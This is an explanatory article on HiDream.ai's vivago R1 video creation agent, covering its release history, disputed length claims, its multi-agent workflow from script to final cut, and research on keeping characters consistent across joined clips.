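# vivago R1: HiDream.ai's video creation agent and its worldwide release

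## What did HiDream.ai release on October 7, 2026?

vivago R1 is an AI system that produces videos from a written description. On October 7, 2026 its maker, the Beijing company HiDream.ai, announced that people anywhere in the world could use it at vivago.ai. A user describes an idea in ordinary language and can add pictures, video or documents for reference. R1 drafts a script and a storyboard (a shot-by-shot plan in pictures and notes), generates the video and edits it, all within one conversation. The user can review the work at each stage and ask for changes, such as a rewritten scene, without setting up separate tools. One production run yields up to five minutes of video, and the user can extend the project through further rounds.

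HiDream.ai also updated Gouda (够搭), the domestic version used in China. It opened vivago's video functions to developers through typed commands, so a program or another AI agent can request a video without anyone visiting the website. Most of what follows about R1's abilities comes from HiDream.ai's own statements, with a few outside checks.

### Models, clips and agents

A video model is a neural network that takes text, images or other video and produces one short new video, called a clip, per run. HiDream.ai's newest video model makes clips of 5 to 20 seconds, according to the company's announcement, *HiDream Unveils HiDream-O1-Video-1.0, a Native Omnimodal Video Model Built for Physical Consistency* (2026). Google's Veo 3.1 makes about 8 seconds at a time, according to Rhea (2026) in *我们让 vivago R1 拍了一部土耳其山寨「星战」，结果出乎意料*, a hands-on test of R1 for the Chinese technology site Leiphone.

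A video agent is software that uses language models to plan a whole video, then calls video, image and sound models to make the parts. R1 is a video agent, and it still makes longer videos by joining clips. Rhea examined R1's settings during the test and found that a single clip could last from 4 to 15 seconds, with 5 as the default. The clips in the test ran for 10 seconds each. A five-minute video takes 30 clips of that length, or 60 at the default. With a video model alone, the user has to decide what each clip shows, keep the hero's face and coat the same in all of them, and cut them together in the right order. A video agent does much of this work.

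The typed commands form a command-line interface (CLI), which lets users run a program by entering text instead of clicking buttons. Scripts and AI agents can issue text commands far more easily than they can operate a web page. HiDream.ai gives the example of a team that develops a marketing campaign in its usual software and uses vivago only for the video.

### The company and its platform

Mei Tao, a computer vision researcher, founded HiDream.ai (智象未来) in March 2023 and runs it as chief executive. The magazine *China Entrepreneur* profiled him in *45岁院士创业，3个月融21亿，把模型卖进街边店* (2026), published on the portal NetEase (网易). Mei spent 12 years at Microsoft Research Asia. In 2017 he published one of the earliest papers on generating video from text with Yao Ting, who later co-founded HiDream.ai and is now its chief technology officer. Their method trained two neural networks against each other,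 one to produce video and one to distinguish it from real video. The computers of the time limited the results to short, low-resolution fragments, and the paper drew little attention inside Microsoft.

Mei then moved to the online retailer JD.com to see where such technology could make money. He considered starting a robotics company but decided against it because factory tasks seemed too varied to standardize. The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 convinced him that the time had come for generated pictures and video. He started HiDream.ai with about a dozen people, nearly all former students and colleagues.

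By August 2026 the company had raised more than 2.1 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) in three rounds that year, at a valuation above $1 billion, according to the 网易 profile. The total is large for a three-year-old firm but modest in this market. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou announced in July that its video generator, Kling, had raised up to $3 billion. The profile also says that from its first year HiDream.ai worked on the principle that a model creates no value by itself and has to reach users through agent products, which helps explain the company's emphasis on an agent. Business customers bring in the revenue, while individual users give quick feedback, which Mei considers vital for data and for overseas markets.

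The vivago platform opened in May 2024. HiDream.ai says it now has more than 70 million users worldwide, a figure reported in *智象未来上线vivago R1，单次可生成5分钟视频* (于, 2026), an article by Yu Lei for the news portal Ifeng. A promotional page from vivago AI that was online in April 2026 listed "2M+ creators". The two figures may well measure different things, such as everyone who ever signed up and people who actively make videos, but HiDream.ai defined neither, so the 70 million figure is hard to interpret.

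R1 is the latest of several products on the platform. In June 2025 the company launched *vivago 2.0*, a web and mobile tool that made images from text and turned still images into video with effects and music. HiDreamClaw, an agent, followed in March 2026. The company's announcement, *AI Agents Enter the Vertical Scenario Era* (2026), said it helped with image and video work from first ideas onward, using HiDream.ai's own models and those of other firms, including Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora.

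### From May to October

R1's direct predecessor, the Vivago Video Agent, launched in May 2026 on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products and users vote on them. It ranked first on its launch day. The launch page, Product Hunt's *Vivago Video Agent*, promised a one-minute story video in 1080p within 40 minutes. Users could inspect the keyframes, still images that set how moments of the video should look, before the system rendered the video. One commenter likened the product to a video version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

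HiDream.ai unveiled R1 itself two months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Reports differ on the day. 智东西's *智象未来发布全球首款无限时长多模态智能体，短剧、vlog、电影都能拍* (2026) gives July 18 and places the launch at a side forum of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Rhea also gives July 18. But 凤凰网科技's *智象未来发布多模态创作智能体vivago R1* (2026), published on July 20, says the launch happened "yesterday", which would be July 19. July 18 is more likely, since two outlets state it outright and one names the session.

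R1 was not yet open to everyone when HiDream.ai unveiled it. The company tested it internally over the summer, though at least one outside reviewer, Rhea, had used it by August 3. At an event on September 8, the company announced that R1 was open to users worldwide, as 于 reported the next morning. 钛媒体's *智象未来 vivago R1 上线，可实现单次5分钟长视频稳定输出* also reported the global launch, dating it to September 9.

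So the worldwide release was already a month old when HiDream.ai announced it in English on October 7. That date is better understood as the start of the company's English-language publicity for R1 than as the product's launch.

### What was new in October

Much of the October announcement repeated September's. Yu's September report had already described the five-minute run, the option to extend it, the update to Gouda, and a library where users save approved characters and settings for later projects. At the September event, creators had shown a story of nearly five minutes based on the Chinese classic *Journey to the West* and an advertisement for a foldable phone. The October announcement used both as examples of what R1 can do. Yu cautioned in September that such videos are meant to show off the product, and that ordinary results depend on the prompt, the reference material and the demands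 of the job.

The CLI is the part of the October 7 release most likely to be new. Neither Yu nor 钛媒体 mentioned one in September. Short news items often leave out developer features, so it may already have existed, but there is no evidence of an official CLI for R1 before October 7.

Some command-line access to vivago existed before October. By April 2026, *hidream model gen* was available on ClawHub, a directory of skills for the agent software OpenClaw. A skill is a packaged set of instructions and code that teaches an AI agent a task. This one uploads images to vivago.ai, requests a picture or a clip, waits for the result and saves it. By June, its documentation on ClawHub recommended its command-line scripts as the easiest route for AI agents. It is not clear whether HiDream.ai wrote or endorsed the skill. It handles single generation jobs, such as animating one photograph, but doesn't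 plan a whole video as R1 does. October's addition seems to be a CLI that HiDream.ai publicly endorses and presents as part of R1's release.

The other new item was a plan to build HiDream-O1-Video-1.0, the company's latest video model, into R1. The model came out on September 17, nine days after R1 opened to the public. HiDream.ai said in October that it would add the model in "an upcoming update" but set no date, so the R1 it promoted on October 7 did not yet include it. It is unclear whether the update has since arrived.

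### "Unlimited" length and the five-minute limit

HiDream.ai's account of how long a video its agents can make has changed several times within half a year.

| Date (2026) | Product | Stated length | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Video Agent | 15 to 60 seconds, with 3 minutes planned | a comment on Product Hunt |
| May | Video Agent | at most 3 minutes | Rhea |
| July | R1 | any length, continuous and coherent | 智东西 |
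| September | R1 | up to 5 minutes per run, longer through further dialogue | 于 |
| October | R1 | up to 5 minutes per run, longer through further rounds | HiDream.ai |

The July claim is about the finished video. Read plainly, it means that someone could ask R1 for a forty-minute film and get one that is coherent throughout. HiDream.ai encouraged that reading by listing feature films among the suitable uses. Under the later claim, a single run has a maximum length, and longer videos require repeated runs. A twenty-minute episode would take at least four runs, one to begin and three to extend. Each time, the user has to give new instructions and check the result, and the characters and places have to stay consistent with the previous part.

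The two claims are compatible if "unlimited" means only that a project could in principle keep growing, since HiDream.ai has named no maximum number of rounds. But almost any video tool is unlimited in that sense, because a user can always generate another clip and attach it to the last one. The July claim was interesting because HiDream.ai promised coherence at any length, and it has offered little support for that part. The longest R1 sample whose length it has given, the *Journey to the West* story, fits within a single run, so it doesn't show how well a video holds together after several extensions.

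In September, 钛媒体 still called R1 the first creation agent of unlimited length, though its headline gave a length of five minutes per run. HiDream.ai left "unlimited" out of its October announcement, which was an improvement because a buyer can test a five-minute limit in an afternoon.

The company's July comparison of R1 with mainstream AI video products also needs correcting. 钛媒体's *智象未来发布全球首个无限时长创作智能体vivago R1* (2026) repeats the claim that those products manage only 15 to 30 seconds, while R1 has no limit. The first figure describes short single shots, while the second describes a video that an agent assembles from many shots. R1's own clips stop at 15 seconds, according to the settings Rhea found, so its individual clips have no length advantage over those products.

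It is fairer to compare R1 with another agent, and the closest is the Video Agent from May. The two accounts of that agent's limit differ, with one giving one minute and the other three. HiDream.ai may have raised the limit after launch, or Rhea may have mistaken the planned three minutes for the actual maximum. R1's five minutes is therefore either five times its predecessor's limit or a little under twice that limit.

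## How does R1 turn a written brief into a finished video?

R1 settles the story first, then the look of the people and places, and then generates video. 智东西 lists the steps as understanding the task, working out a storyline, writing the storyboard, generating the core material and generating the long video. HiDream.ai's later announcements add sound and editing to these steps. This order saves work because a user can change a sentence in a script in seconds, whereas changing a finished clip usually means generating it again.

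The example below is based on the phone advertisement from the September event, in which a designer captures ideas throughout the day with a red foldable phone. HiDream.ai's announcement includes only that premise, so the brief, scenes and timings are a reconstruction to illustrate what each step needs and produces. The creator's real project may have looked quite different.

### The brief and the production plan

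R1 keeps the user's request and reference files in the project, so later messages can build on them. For the phone ad, the creator might ask for a warm, realistic one-minute film about a designer who uses the phone from morning to night, and attach photographs of the phone closed, half open and fully open. In an ad, the photographs matter more than the wording of the request, because customers would notice a hinge on the wrong side or the wrong shade of red.

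R1's lead agent interprets the request and draws up a production plan. According to 于, it splits the idea into jobs for specialist agents, which handle the script, storyboard, characters, settings and sound. HiDream.ai's announcements don't include a sample plan, but the plan would at least have to set the length of the ad, the people and places in it, and the order of the jobs, because every specialist depends on those choices.

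A short brief leaves most of this open, and the software fills the gaps. Chris Messina, who submitted R1's predecessor, the May Video Agent, to Product Hunt, was impressed by a demonstration in which it worked from his profile picture and a one-line request for a live-action superhero story with heavy dialogue and several twists. By his account, the agent cast him as the hero, renamed him Arthur and invented a villain called Evelyn.

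An advertiser would want to catch invented details early, particularly if R1 gives the phone a feature it doesn't have. HiDream.ai says users can review and revise scripts, storyboards, images and video. It doesn't list the plan, so users may first see how R1 understood the brief when they read the script.

### The script and storyboard

R1 turns the plan into a storyline and a script, which sets out the scenes, the action in each and any spoken lines. The user can change the script at this point, for example by asking for a different turn in the plot. In the phone ad, the script might follow the designer from waking up to finishing a lamp inspired by things she saw that day. If the user found the voice-over too pushy, they could ask for half as many words.

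The storyboard divides the script into shots and sets their framing, movement and timing. This is harder than drawing one picture per line of script because, according to 智东西, a good storyboard depends on pacing and mood, and a vlog, a short drama and a product clip each need different kinds of shots. For example, a drama might hide its hero's face for the first minute, but most advertisers would want their product shown sooner.

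A storyboard for a 60-second version of the ad could look like this. All of it is invented for illustration.

| Clip | Picture | Sound | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dawn; a hand picks up the closed phone from a bedside table | birdsong, music begins | 5 |
| 2 | On a tram, the designer unfolds the phone and sketches the curve of a bridge | tram noise, voice-over | 8 |
| 3 | In her studio, she shows the sketch to a colleague | two lines of dialogue | 8 |
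| 4 | At a market, she photographs a stack of ceramic bowls | street noise | 10 |
| 5 | Close-up of the open screen, with sketch and photograph side by side | music rises | 8 |
| 6 | She builds a lamp from cardboard | cutting and folding | 8 |
| 7 | Evening; the finished lamp lights the room, the phone open beside it | voice-over | 8 |
| 8 | The phone folds shut and the product name appears | a click, music ends | 5 |

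All eight clips fit the range of 4 to 15 seconds that Rhea found in R1's settings. At this stage the creator can still make many changes with little rework. If the client prefers a bicycle to a tram, R1 only has to revise one row of the storyboard and a line or two of the script. After rendering, R1 would have to make a new keyframe, a new clip and new background noise for the same change, and possibly adjust the shots on either side.

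### Characters, places and keyframes

R1 next turns the written descriptions into pictures. According to 于, it generates characters, scenes and key images before the video. It works from the script, the storyboard and whatever the user uploaded. For the phone ad, the outputs would include pictures of the designer from several angles, her studio, the tram and the phone in each of its positions, followed by keyframes that combine them.

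HiDream.ai explained this stage more fully for the May agent than for R1. In its 15-second mode, the May agent used a storyboard of nine frames. For one-minute stories, the company switched to a shared set of production assets (character sheets, concept pictures of the settings and important props), which the agent consulted while rendering the video from the script. R1 probably works similarly, since it came out only two months later and also uses reference assets to limit drift.

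One Product Hunt commenter asked whether the one-minute video was locked to the keyframes once the user had approved them. Staff replied that the nine-frame plan governed the short mode, while the longer mode gave the camera more freedom. So a user who approves a still of the designer on the tram may not get exactly that composition in the finished video. Her face, her clothes and the phone are more likely to match the still than the camera angle is.

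These pictures also give the creator a last chance to fix a mistake that runs through the whole ad with little rework. Suppose R1 puts the designer in a red jacket, which draws attention away from the red phone. If the creator changes the jacket on the character sheet, later pictures can use the corrected version. If nobody notices until the clips are ready, the creator may need to replace all four clips that show her.

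It is unclear whether R1 waits for approval at each stage or continues unless the user steps in. According to the May agent's launch page, users would see the keyframes before rendering. HiDream.ai said in its October announcement that creators can review work "as the work progresses", which could mean either. Users who want to approve each stage should probably use their first message to ask R1 to pause.

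### Clips, sound and the final cut

A video model then generates each clip from a description of the action, a length and, usually, the keyframe or other reference images. R1 could request all eight clips for the phone ad at once, but it would have to request them in order if each clip started from the last frame of the previous one. HiDream.ai does not say which approach R1 takes.

R1 requests sound along with the pictures by default, according to Rhea. That would cover the tram noise and the studio dialogue, which belong to single clips. Music and voice-over are harder because they run across cuts, and music generated separately for each of the eight clips would not match. R1 has an agent for audio, and 智东西 says the system coordinates music with the story and pictures, so it presumably lays continuous music over the joined clips. HiDream.ai has not described that step.

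Editing puts the clips in order, trims them and balances the sound. The user can then ask for revisions in the same chat. 于 says these can change the characters, plot, visual style or sound effects. None of HiDream.ai's descriptions mentions a timeline, the strip editors normally use to move a cut by a fraction of a second. A request such as "fold the phone exactly on the last drumbeat" may therefore be hard to meet in R1, and a professional might prefer to finish the cut in ordinary editing software.

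Revisions can also take time. In May, HiDream.ai staff said on Product Hunt that a one-minute video took 40 to 50 minutes, which they attributed to keeping the frames coherent. The 15-second mode allowed up to ten rounds of changes by chat, while a three-minute mode, then in testing, had no such limit. HiDream.ai's announcements don't include a rendering time for R1 or specify whether it can replace one clip without changing the others, which would matter a lot to anyone revising a five-minute video.

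### HD-AgentOS

HD-AgentOS, the software that runs this process, starts the agents, passes work between them and keeps track of the information they need. It doesn't replace an operating system such as Windows or Linux. 智东西 describes it as having three layers.

The resource layer holds the basic tools that agents can call, which would typically do things like generate one picture or join two video files. The system layer runs and monitors the agents and handles risk control and security. In the phone ad, it might detect that the request for clip 4 had failed and resend it. The capability layer packages models, tools, knowledge and procedures as skills for a particular field, such as a procedure for making product advertisements. These examples are inferred, because 智东西's account describes each layer in only one sentence. It doesn't specify what the risk controls look for, which could be illegal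 content, runaway costs or both.

HD-AgentOS also manages the context that the agents share. A language model can use only what is in its input, apart from what it learned in training. If the creator says in the chat that the designer is left-handed, the agent drawing the keyframes can use that detail only if the system passes it on. Similarly, unless the system records that the client disliked the red jacket, another agent may put the jacket back in three scenes later.

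In May, HiDream.ai was testing memory that would persist across projects. Staff described it on Product Hunt as a text file that recorded a brand's visual style and rules. When the agent detected a recurring preference or a mistake to avoid, it would ask the team for permission to add it to the file. Users would be able to edit the file and keep separate versions for different campaigns. R1 has since gained a library of saved characters and other assets, but HiDream.ai does not mention an editable file of brand rules in its announcements of R1.

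### SkillHub

SkillHub is R1's library of reusable workflows, which spare users from explaining the same production steps every time. HiDream.ai's examples are developing a product ad and a narrative short. For the phone ad, a product workflow might have R1 ask for photographs of the phone, plan an early close-up and leave room for the product name at the end. These details are guesses, but they show how such a workflow could differ from one for a drama.

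In early August, Rhea found 17 skills in R1 for video, images, online retail and social media. They were probably an early form of SkillHub, which HiDream.ai named in its October announcement. Some did a single job, such as turning text or reference pictures into a clip. Another, cinematic-story-director, handled whole stories. Rhea considered it the most mature of the 17 and got the best results from it.

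Users may not need to choose a skill themselves. According to 于, R1 selects the tools it needs after the user describes the goal. This is convenient for beginners, but R1 could choose wrongly. If it treats the phone ad as a short drama, it may produce an attractive story in which the phone hardly appears. Users can reduce that risk by naming the kind of video they want in the brief.

### Several agents or one?

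According to 智东西, Mei Tao, the company's chief executive, argues that a single agent cannot complete a creative task that has many linked stages and demands high precision. He says several agents can, if they divide the work as a professional team does. Mei has a commercial interest in this argument because the company presented an agent platform as a central part of its business at the same conference, 凤凰网科技 reports.

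Dividing the work among agents reduces how much each one has to read. By the time the phone ad reaches its sound stage, the project contains a brief, a script, eight shot descriptions and perhaps forty chat messages. An agent that has to read all of it may overlook an instruction in the middle. An audio agent could work from the script and timings alone, without the argument about the jacket. Agents can also work in parallel, so once the storyboard is ready, separate agents can prepare the eight keyframes at the same time.

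But every handover can lose information. If the creator asks for an unhurried mood and the lead agent passes on only the list of shots, the audio agent may choose fast music. Shared context can prevent this, but the more each agent has to read, the less it gains from having a narrow job. Extra agents also do little to speed up the early stages, because the storyboard can't begin until there is a script to divide.

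The comparison with a film crew has limits too. People specialize partly because camera work and sound design each take years to learn, but one language model can write both a script and a shot list, and a skill can give it the instructions for either. HiDream.ai's announcements don't name the language models behind R1's agents, so the specialists could all be the same model with different instructions. From the outside, R1 can even look like a single agent. Rhea describes it as an orchestrating agent driven by skills and groups it with Anthropic's Skills.

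A fair test of the division of labor would give one agent and a group of agents the same briefs, models, tools and computing budget, then compare their videos. HiDream.ai instead cites R1's usable rate of 85%, which it attributes to HD-AgentOS and says is higher than the industry average. Rival products use different models and methods, so even an accurate comparison with them could not show what the division of labor contributes. R1's progress since May can't show this either, because the May agent already had what the company called "a swarm of AI directors".

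Recent research gives Mei some indirect support. Rhea describes a Tencent team's system in which one agent writes the script, a second directs several existing video models and a third checks the results. Rhea cites it as evidence that long videos currently require joining clips from existing models, since one model can produce only about 8 to 12 seconds at a time. This strongly supports having software plan and assemble the clips, but it is weaker support for using several agents, because a single agent could call the same video models.

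The third agent in the Tencent system may be the best argument for Mei's side. It checks the clips against the brief, and because it did not write the script, its input does not include the writer's assumptions. HiDream.ai's lists of R1's specialists do not mention a checker, though they may be incomplete. Mei's claim that one agent cannot do the job still goes further than the evidence. More plausibly, several agents help with parallel work and checking, and one capable agent could handle much of the writing and planning.

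### Which models make the pictures and sound?

HiDream.ai has not named the video model that R1 used at its October release. Rhea tried to identify it from the requests that the website sent during the August test, but they went only to vivago's own addresses, which means that vivago's servers choose and call the models where users can't see it. The website showed functions such as text-to-video, but no model names.

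The rest of the platform offers clues. *What is vivago.ai?*, a vivago page online in April 2026, calls the service a "model aggregator", meaning it offers models from several companies in one place. It lists OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and 3.1, and two versions of Kling for video, and Google's Nano Banana Pro, Seedream v4 and Kling O1 for images. Rhea found a similar list in a file that vivago publishes for AI systems to read, and that list also included HiDream.ai's own Vivago 2.0. Rhea concluded that vivago combines its own models with other companies' and adds its own planning software.

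R1 could therefore be using HiDream.ai's models, outside ones or a mixture. The April list doesn't show which, because it describes the whole platform and predates R1. Some of it may also be out of date, since OpenAI closed the consumer version of Sora 2 that same month, according to Rhea. Users can't easily tell when HiDream.ai changes models. If an advertiser orders a second phone ad in December and the skin tones or camera movement look different, a new video model may be the reason.

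More is known about the May agent. Company staff called HiDream.ai's image model, HiDream-O1-Image, the agent's "backbone". Messina wrote on the launch page that the agent could also use Nano Banana Pro, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's video model Seedance. He had seen a demonstration, so he may well have heard this from the company, but staff did not confirm it in their replies. He did not say which tasks went to which model.

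Cai, Chen, Gao and colleagues' *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes the open version of the image model. The model can create pictures from text, edit existing ones, generate storyboards and place a person or object from reference photographs in a new scene. One example combines ten reference pictures into a single image of a boy with particular clothes and toys. A keyframe for the phone ad similarly has to combine the designer, the phone and the tram. The model also accepts boxes that mark where each subject should go.

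The model comes with a separate prompt agent, which expands a short request before the image model receives it. The agent works out the layout, the appearance of the subjects, the physics of the scene and any text to be shown, then writes a fuller description in English. By default it uses Gemma 4, an open language model from Google. "Designer sketches on a tram" might become a paragraph that specifies where she sits, how she holds the open phone and where the light comes from. R1 may do something similar when it turns a storyboard into pictures, but HiDream.ai has not said whether R1 uses this agent.

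Two Product Hunt commenters said that HiDream-O1-Image ranked first on Artificial Analysis, a site that compares AI models. Cai and colleagues report that one open version entered the site's text-to-image ranking in eighth place, and call that version the likely new leader among models with downloadable weights. The commenters may have meant this narrower category.

### The next video model and its rankings

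HiDream.ai plans to add its HiDream-O1-Video-1.0 model to R1. The model generates 1080p clips of up to 20 seconds and produces the sound together with the pictures. HiDream.ai says this synchronizes speech with lip movements and noises with actions. In the phone ad, for example, the click in clip 8 should come just as the phone closes.

The new model would let R1 build long videos from fewer clips. A five-minute video would need at least 15 clips of 20 seconds, compared with 20 at the 15-second limit that Rhea found. Fewer joins mean fewer places where a face or a room can change. The model can also choose a clip's length to suit the action, so that it doesn't fill spare seconds with pauses or slow motion. This could conflict with R1's storyboard, which has to add up to 60 seconds for a 60-second advertising slot, even if the model would make the shot of the designer folding cardboard a little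 longer. HiDream.ai has not explained whether the model or the storyboard would set the length.

At the September launch, HiDream.ai said the model ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's list of models that turn a picture into a video with sound. The company also reported a rank on the picture-to-video list of Arena.ai, where users compare two anonymous results and vote for the better one. It gave that rank as eighth in September but seventh in October, although both figures supposedly described the model's position at launch. DoNews' *一家AI初创公司，凭什么跻身全球视频模型第一梯队？* (2026), a column published the day after the launch, also gives the rank as eighth. The model probably moved up a place later, and HiDream.ai used the newer number without changing the description.

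The DoNews column places HiDream.ai in the leading group of Chinese video developers and praises a clip of a racing car whose engine drops in pitch as it passes the camera. It also names MiniMax H3 and Seedance among the models ahead of HiDream.ai's on the Artificial Analysis list. Fourth place is a good result for a company of HiDream.ai's size.

Both lists compare models on single clips made from a supplied picture. R1 uses a video model in much the same way when it animates a keyframe, so the ranks are a reasonable guide to how good one shot could look after the update. They don't apply to the videos R1 made in October with another, unnamed model. They also can't show whether the designer in clip 6 still looks like the woman on the tram in clip 2, because neither list tests whether separate shots match.

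## How can a video made of many clips keep the same characters and places?

A video model makes each clip only from the text and pictures in that request, with no record of earlier clips. If the request for the tram scene in the phone ad mentions only "a designer in her thirties", the model will generate a woman who fits that description, then a different one for the studio scene. For the clips to match, the agent has to include enough information about the characters and places in every request.

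Keeping characters and places the same gets harder as videos get longer. A five-minute video takes 15 to 60 clips, depending on how long each clip is. Suppose each clip had a 98% chance of showing the designer correctly, independently of the others. All 15 clips would be right about 74% of the time, but all 60 only about 30%. Real mistakes are less independent, and a user can replace a bad clip. Still, a method that looks dependable in a 15-second demonstration can easily fail over five minutes.

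### How small errors build up

The simplest way to connect clips is to start each one from the last frame of the one before. This avoids a visible jump between clips, but the model copies any errors in that frame and adds small ones of its own. If a red phone looks slightly orange at the end of clip 1, it starts clip 2 slightly orange, and the model isn't given another image that shows the right color.

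Part of the cause is training. *Helios* (2026) explains that a model learns from clean videos, but in use it has to continue from its own imperfect output. *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) traces most of the damage to fine detail that the model adds in the last steps of making a clip. Nobody would notice these flaws in a short video, but they grow with every clip that builds on them.

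*OmniVR* (2026) measured color drift in film restoration. The system processed 12 archive recordings of 30 to 45 seconds in windows of about 5 seconds, each sharing one frame with the window before. The colors drifted from those of the first window at a nearly constant rate, reaching a difference of 4.1 on a scale where most people start to notice at around 2. When the researchers tied the later windows to a frame from the first window instead, the drift fell by about 70%. Restoration starts from real footage, which should help keep the picture stable, so video generated from scratch may well drift faster.

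A last frame also leaves out everything that is off screen at that moment. If a clip ends on a close-up of the designer's sketch, the next clip starts with no image of her face to work from. Zhang and Agrawala (2025), in *Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation*, call this kind of loss "forgetting" and the build-up of errors "drifting". They point out that reducing one can worsen the other, because a model that draws on more of the earlier video forgets less but also picks up more of its mistakes.

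Zhang and Agrawala compared several ways of making long videos with the same open video model, using 30-second videos as their standard long test. They measured drift as the difference in quality between the first and last 15% of frames. The clarity score changed by 9.5 points with simple chaining and by 2.9 points with a fixed picture as an anchor. The anchor also raised the score for keeping the same face from 73% to 80%. Ratings from paired votes imply that people would prefer the anchored version about seven times in ten.

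### Reference assets

Most systems for long video now use some form of fixed reference. Before rendering, the system makes or accepts a picture of each character, place and important prop, then attaches the relevant ones to every request. The system can then generate clip 40 from the same picture of a character that it used for clip 2, even if clip 39 turned out badly. This requires only a few images and the time to approve them.

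HiDream.ai's May agent used this method for its one-minute videos instead of the nine-frame storyboard it used for 15-second ones. One reason may have been the number of pictures that would have to match each other. The storyboard had about one picture for every 1.7 seconds, and at that rate a one-minute video would need 36 pictures and a five-minute video 180.

On Product Hunt, HiDream.ai staff said the shared assets ensured "zero character drift". The company published no measurements to support this, and research gives reason to doubt it. In *ViMax*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested a version of their video agent whose shots shared character portraits but had no other links. Its consistency score was 8.7% lower than the full system's, the largest drop in that comparison. They concluded that portraits alone can't preserve people's identity, the layout of a room or the state of a scene.

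A character sheet shows a person in a single state. If the designer gets caught in the rain, her hair should still be wet in the next shot, but the sheet shows it dry. Places are harder, because a picture of the studio shows it from only one side. When the camera turns around, the model has to generate the opposite wall without a reference, and the wall may look different each time. *MVAgent* (2026), a system from the University of Exeter and Alibaba, first generates a clip in which the camera travels through the room, then picks the view from that clip that best fits each shot.

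A strong anchor may also slow the story. In *Clean Forcing* (2026), the settings that most reduced drift generally produced scenes that stayed closer to their opening. The effect may come from the reference videos, many of which were five-second clips in which little changed. Across individual videos, drift and lack of progress were almost uncorrelated, so a system can probably keep a character consistent while the story progresses. But a low drift score alone doesn't show that the story is progressing.

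### Keyframes

Keyframes apply the references to a particular shot. In *VideoMemory* (2026), a typical example, an image model makes each keyframe, a still image, from the shot's description and the stored pictures of everyone and everything in it. A video model then animates the still. This requires generating one extra image per shot.

Keyframes are limited because a still image fixes only one instant. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the keyframe showed a character on a treadmill, and the video model animated the character running off it. Their image model also performed poorly on crowded scenes in which people touched each other. *EM-Vid* (2026) adds that keyframe methods usually keep only a few subjects consistent, and that the shots have little influence on each other once video generation begins.

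A system can add another keyframe at the end of the clip, so that the model has to finish on a known picture. Zhang and Agrawala say that access to even one later frame gets rid of drift, but in one matched pair of versions they measured, the change in clarity fell only from 3.2 points to 2.7. Fixing the end can also make movement look unnatural if the end picture is badly planned, according to Do, Song and colleagues (2026) in *A²RD*, a study from Google Cloud and the National University of Singapore. For example, a designer who has to cross the whole studio in five seconds may appear to slide.

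### Memory of earlier shots

A system can also save pictures from finished clips and use them in later requests. These pictures capture details that no character sheet would contain, such as a half-built lamp and the scraps of cardboard around it. *StoryMem* (2025) selects frames from each new shot and keeps only those that add something new to the frames already stored. It keeps the earliest frames permanently as anchors. Space for recent frames is limited, so it removes the oldest of them when that space is full.

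The most recent frame is often the wrong one to use. *OneStory* (2025) gives the example of a shot of the hero, followed by a shot of someone else and then another of the hero. The third shot should draw mainly on the first. OneStory's system scores earlier frames by their relevance to the new shot. In the phone ad, clip 5 shows only the screen, so clip 6 would need the designer's face from clip 4 and perhaps her studio from clip 3.

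The gaps can be much longer in real stories. *EntityBench* (2026), a test set from researchers at ByteDance and Rice University, contains 140 episodes based on films and other narrative media. The hardest episodes run to 50 shots, and a character, place or object can be absent for up to 48 of them. At 5 seconds per shot, that is four minutes.

Memory can also preserve mistakes. If a blurred frame is stored, later shots have little to copy from. *GroundShot* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which a character's first appearance doesn't show them well. It generates the shots out of story order so that a good view comes first. This would help the phone ad, because clip 1 shows only the designer's hand. A system like this might generate the studio scene first and the dawn shot later.

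Relying on earlier shots also takes time, since a clip can't start until the clips it depends on are ready. *UnityShots* (2026) points out that a store of earlier shots can grow with every shot, while a system that keeps only recent shots will start to drift once it no longer has the opening. *UnityShots* uses two stores of fixed size, one for the opening shot and one for the end of the previous shot.

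### Generating several shots together

Some models produce several shots in one run, so each shot can influence the others during generation. *MoGA* (2025) presents a one-minute video of 1,441 frames made this way. In its examples, details such as the shape of a cabinet stayed the same from shot to shot, although the prompts didn't specify them. In videos joined from clips made by another model, EchoShot, both people and backgrounds changed. These are selected examples, so they are better evidence of what the method can do than of how often it succeeds.

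The main obstacle to joint generation is the amount of computation. In a standard design, the model compares every part of the video with every other part, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A five-minute video would need about 25 times as many comparisons as a one-minute video. MoGA reduces the number of comparisons, but its longest example is only slightly over a minute. Joint generation also makes revisions awkward, because replacing one shot may mean regenerating the whole group.

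HiDream.ai makes a similar claim for its newest video model. According to *HiDream Unveils HiDream-O1-Video-1.0, a Native Omnimodal Video Model Built for Physical Consistency*, the model first plans the story and each character's state, then generates pictures and movement under shared constraints. This could help a lot within a clip, but each clip lasts at most 20 seconds, so R1 would still need other methods to make 15 clips match.

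### Checking and redoing

An agent can use a model that reads images to compare each result with the plan and reject the failures. ViMax makes two versions of each keyframe and keeps the one that scores better. Without this step, its consistency score fell by 3.8%.

Making more than two versions of each keyframe lowered the score, from 0.557 with two to 0.504 with three and 0.519 with four. Huang and colleagues think that extra versions give the judge more chances to pick a plausible picture with the wrong face or setting. That may be right, but it's odd that going from two versions to three did slightly more harm than removing every link between the shots, which left a score of 0.509. The test had only 35 stories, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

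A²RD checks the finished clips as well as the stills, which takes much more computation. It makes up to six images and six videos for every clip it keeps. A five-minute video of 40 clips could therefore require generating 240 videos and discarding 200 of them.

### How well do complete systems work?

HiDream.ai has not published enough about R1 to show which of these methods it combines, so research systems are the best guide to what is possible. ViMax, from the University of Hong Kong and two other Chinese universities, follows roughly the same steps as R1 from script to keyframes. It also works out which camera positions depend on each other. If two shots show the same conversation from opposite sides, it generates a short camera move between them and takes both views from that move, so the furniture stays in place. Shots that don't depend on each other can be generated at the same time.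 The code is public on GitHub under the HKUDS account.

Huang and colleagues tested ViMax on 35 stories written by a language model, each 8 to 16 shots long. Some stories put one person in changing settings, some showed one room from many angles, and others had several people acting together. A program compared every pair of shots in each video and averaged their similarity. ViMax scored 0.557, ahead of 0.527 for HoloCine, which generates shots jointly, and 0.517 for AniMaker, another agent. Google's Veo 3.1 on its own scored 0.501, so the planning around it raised the score by about 11%.

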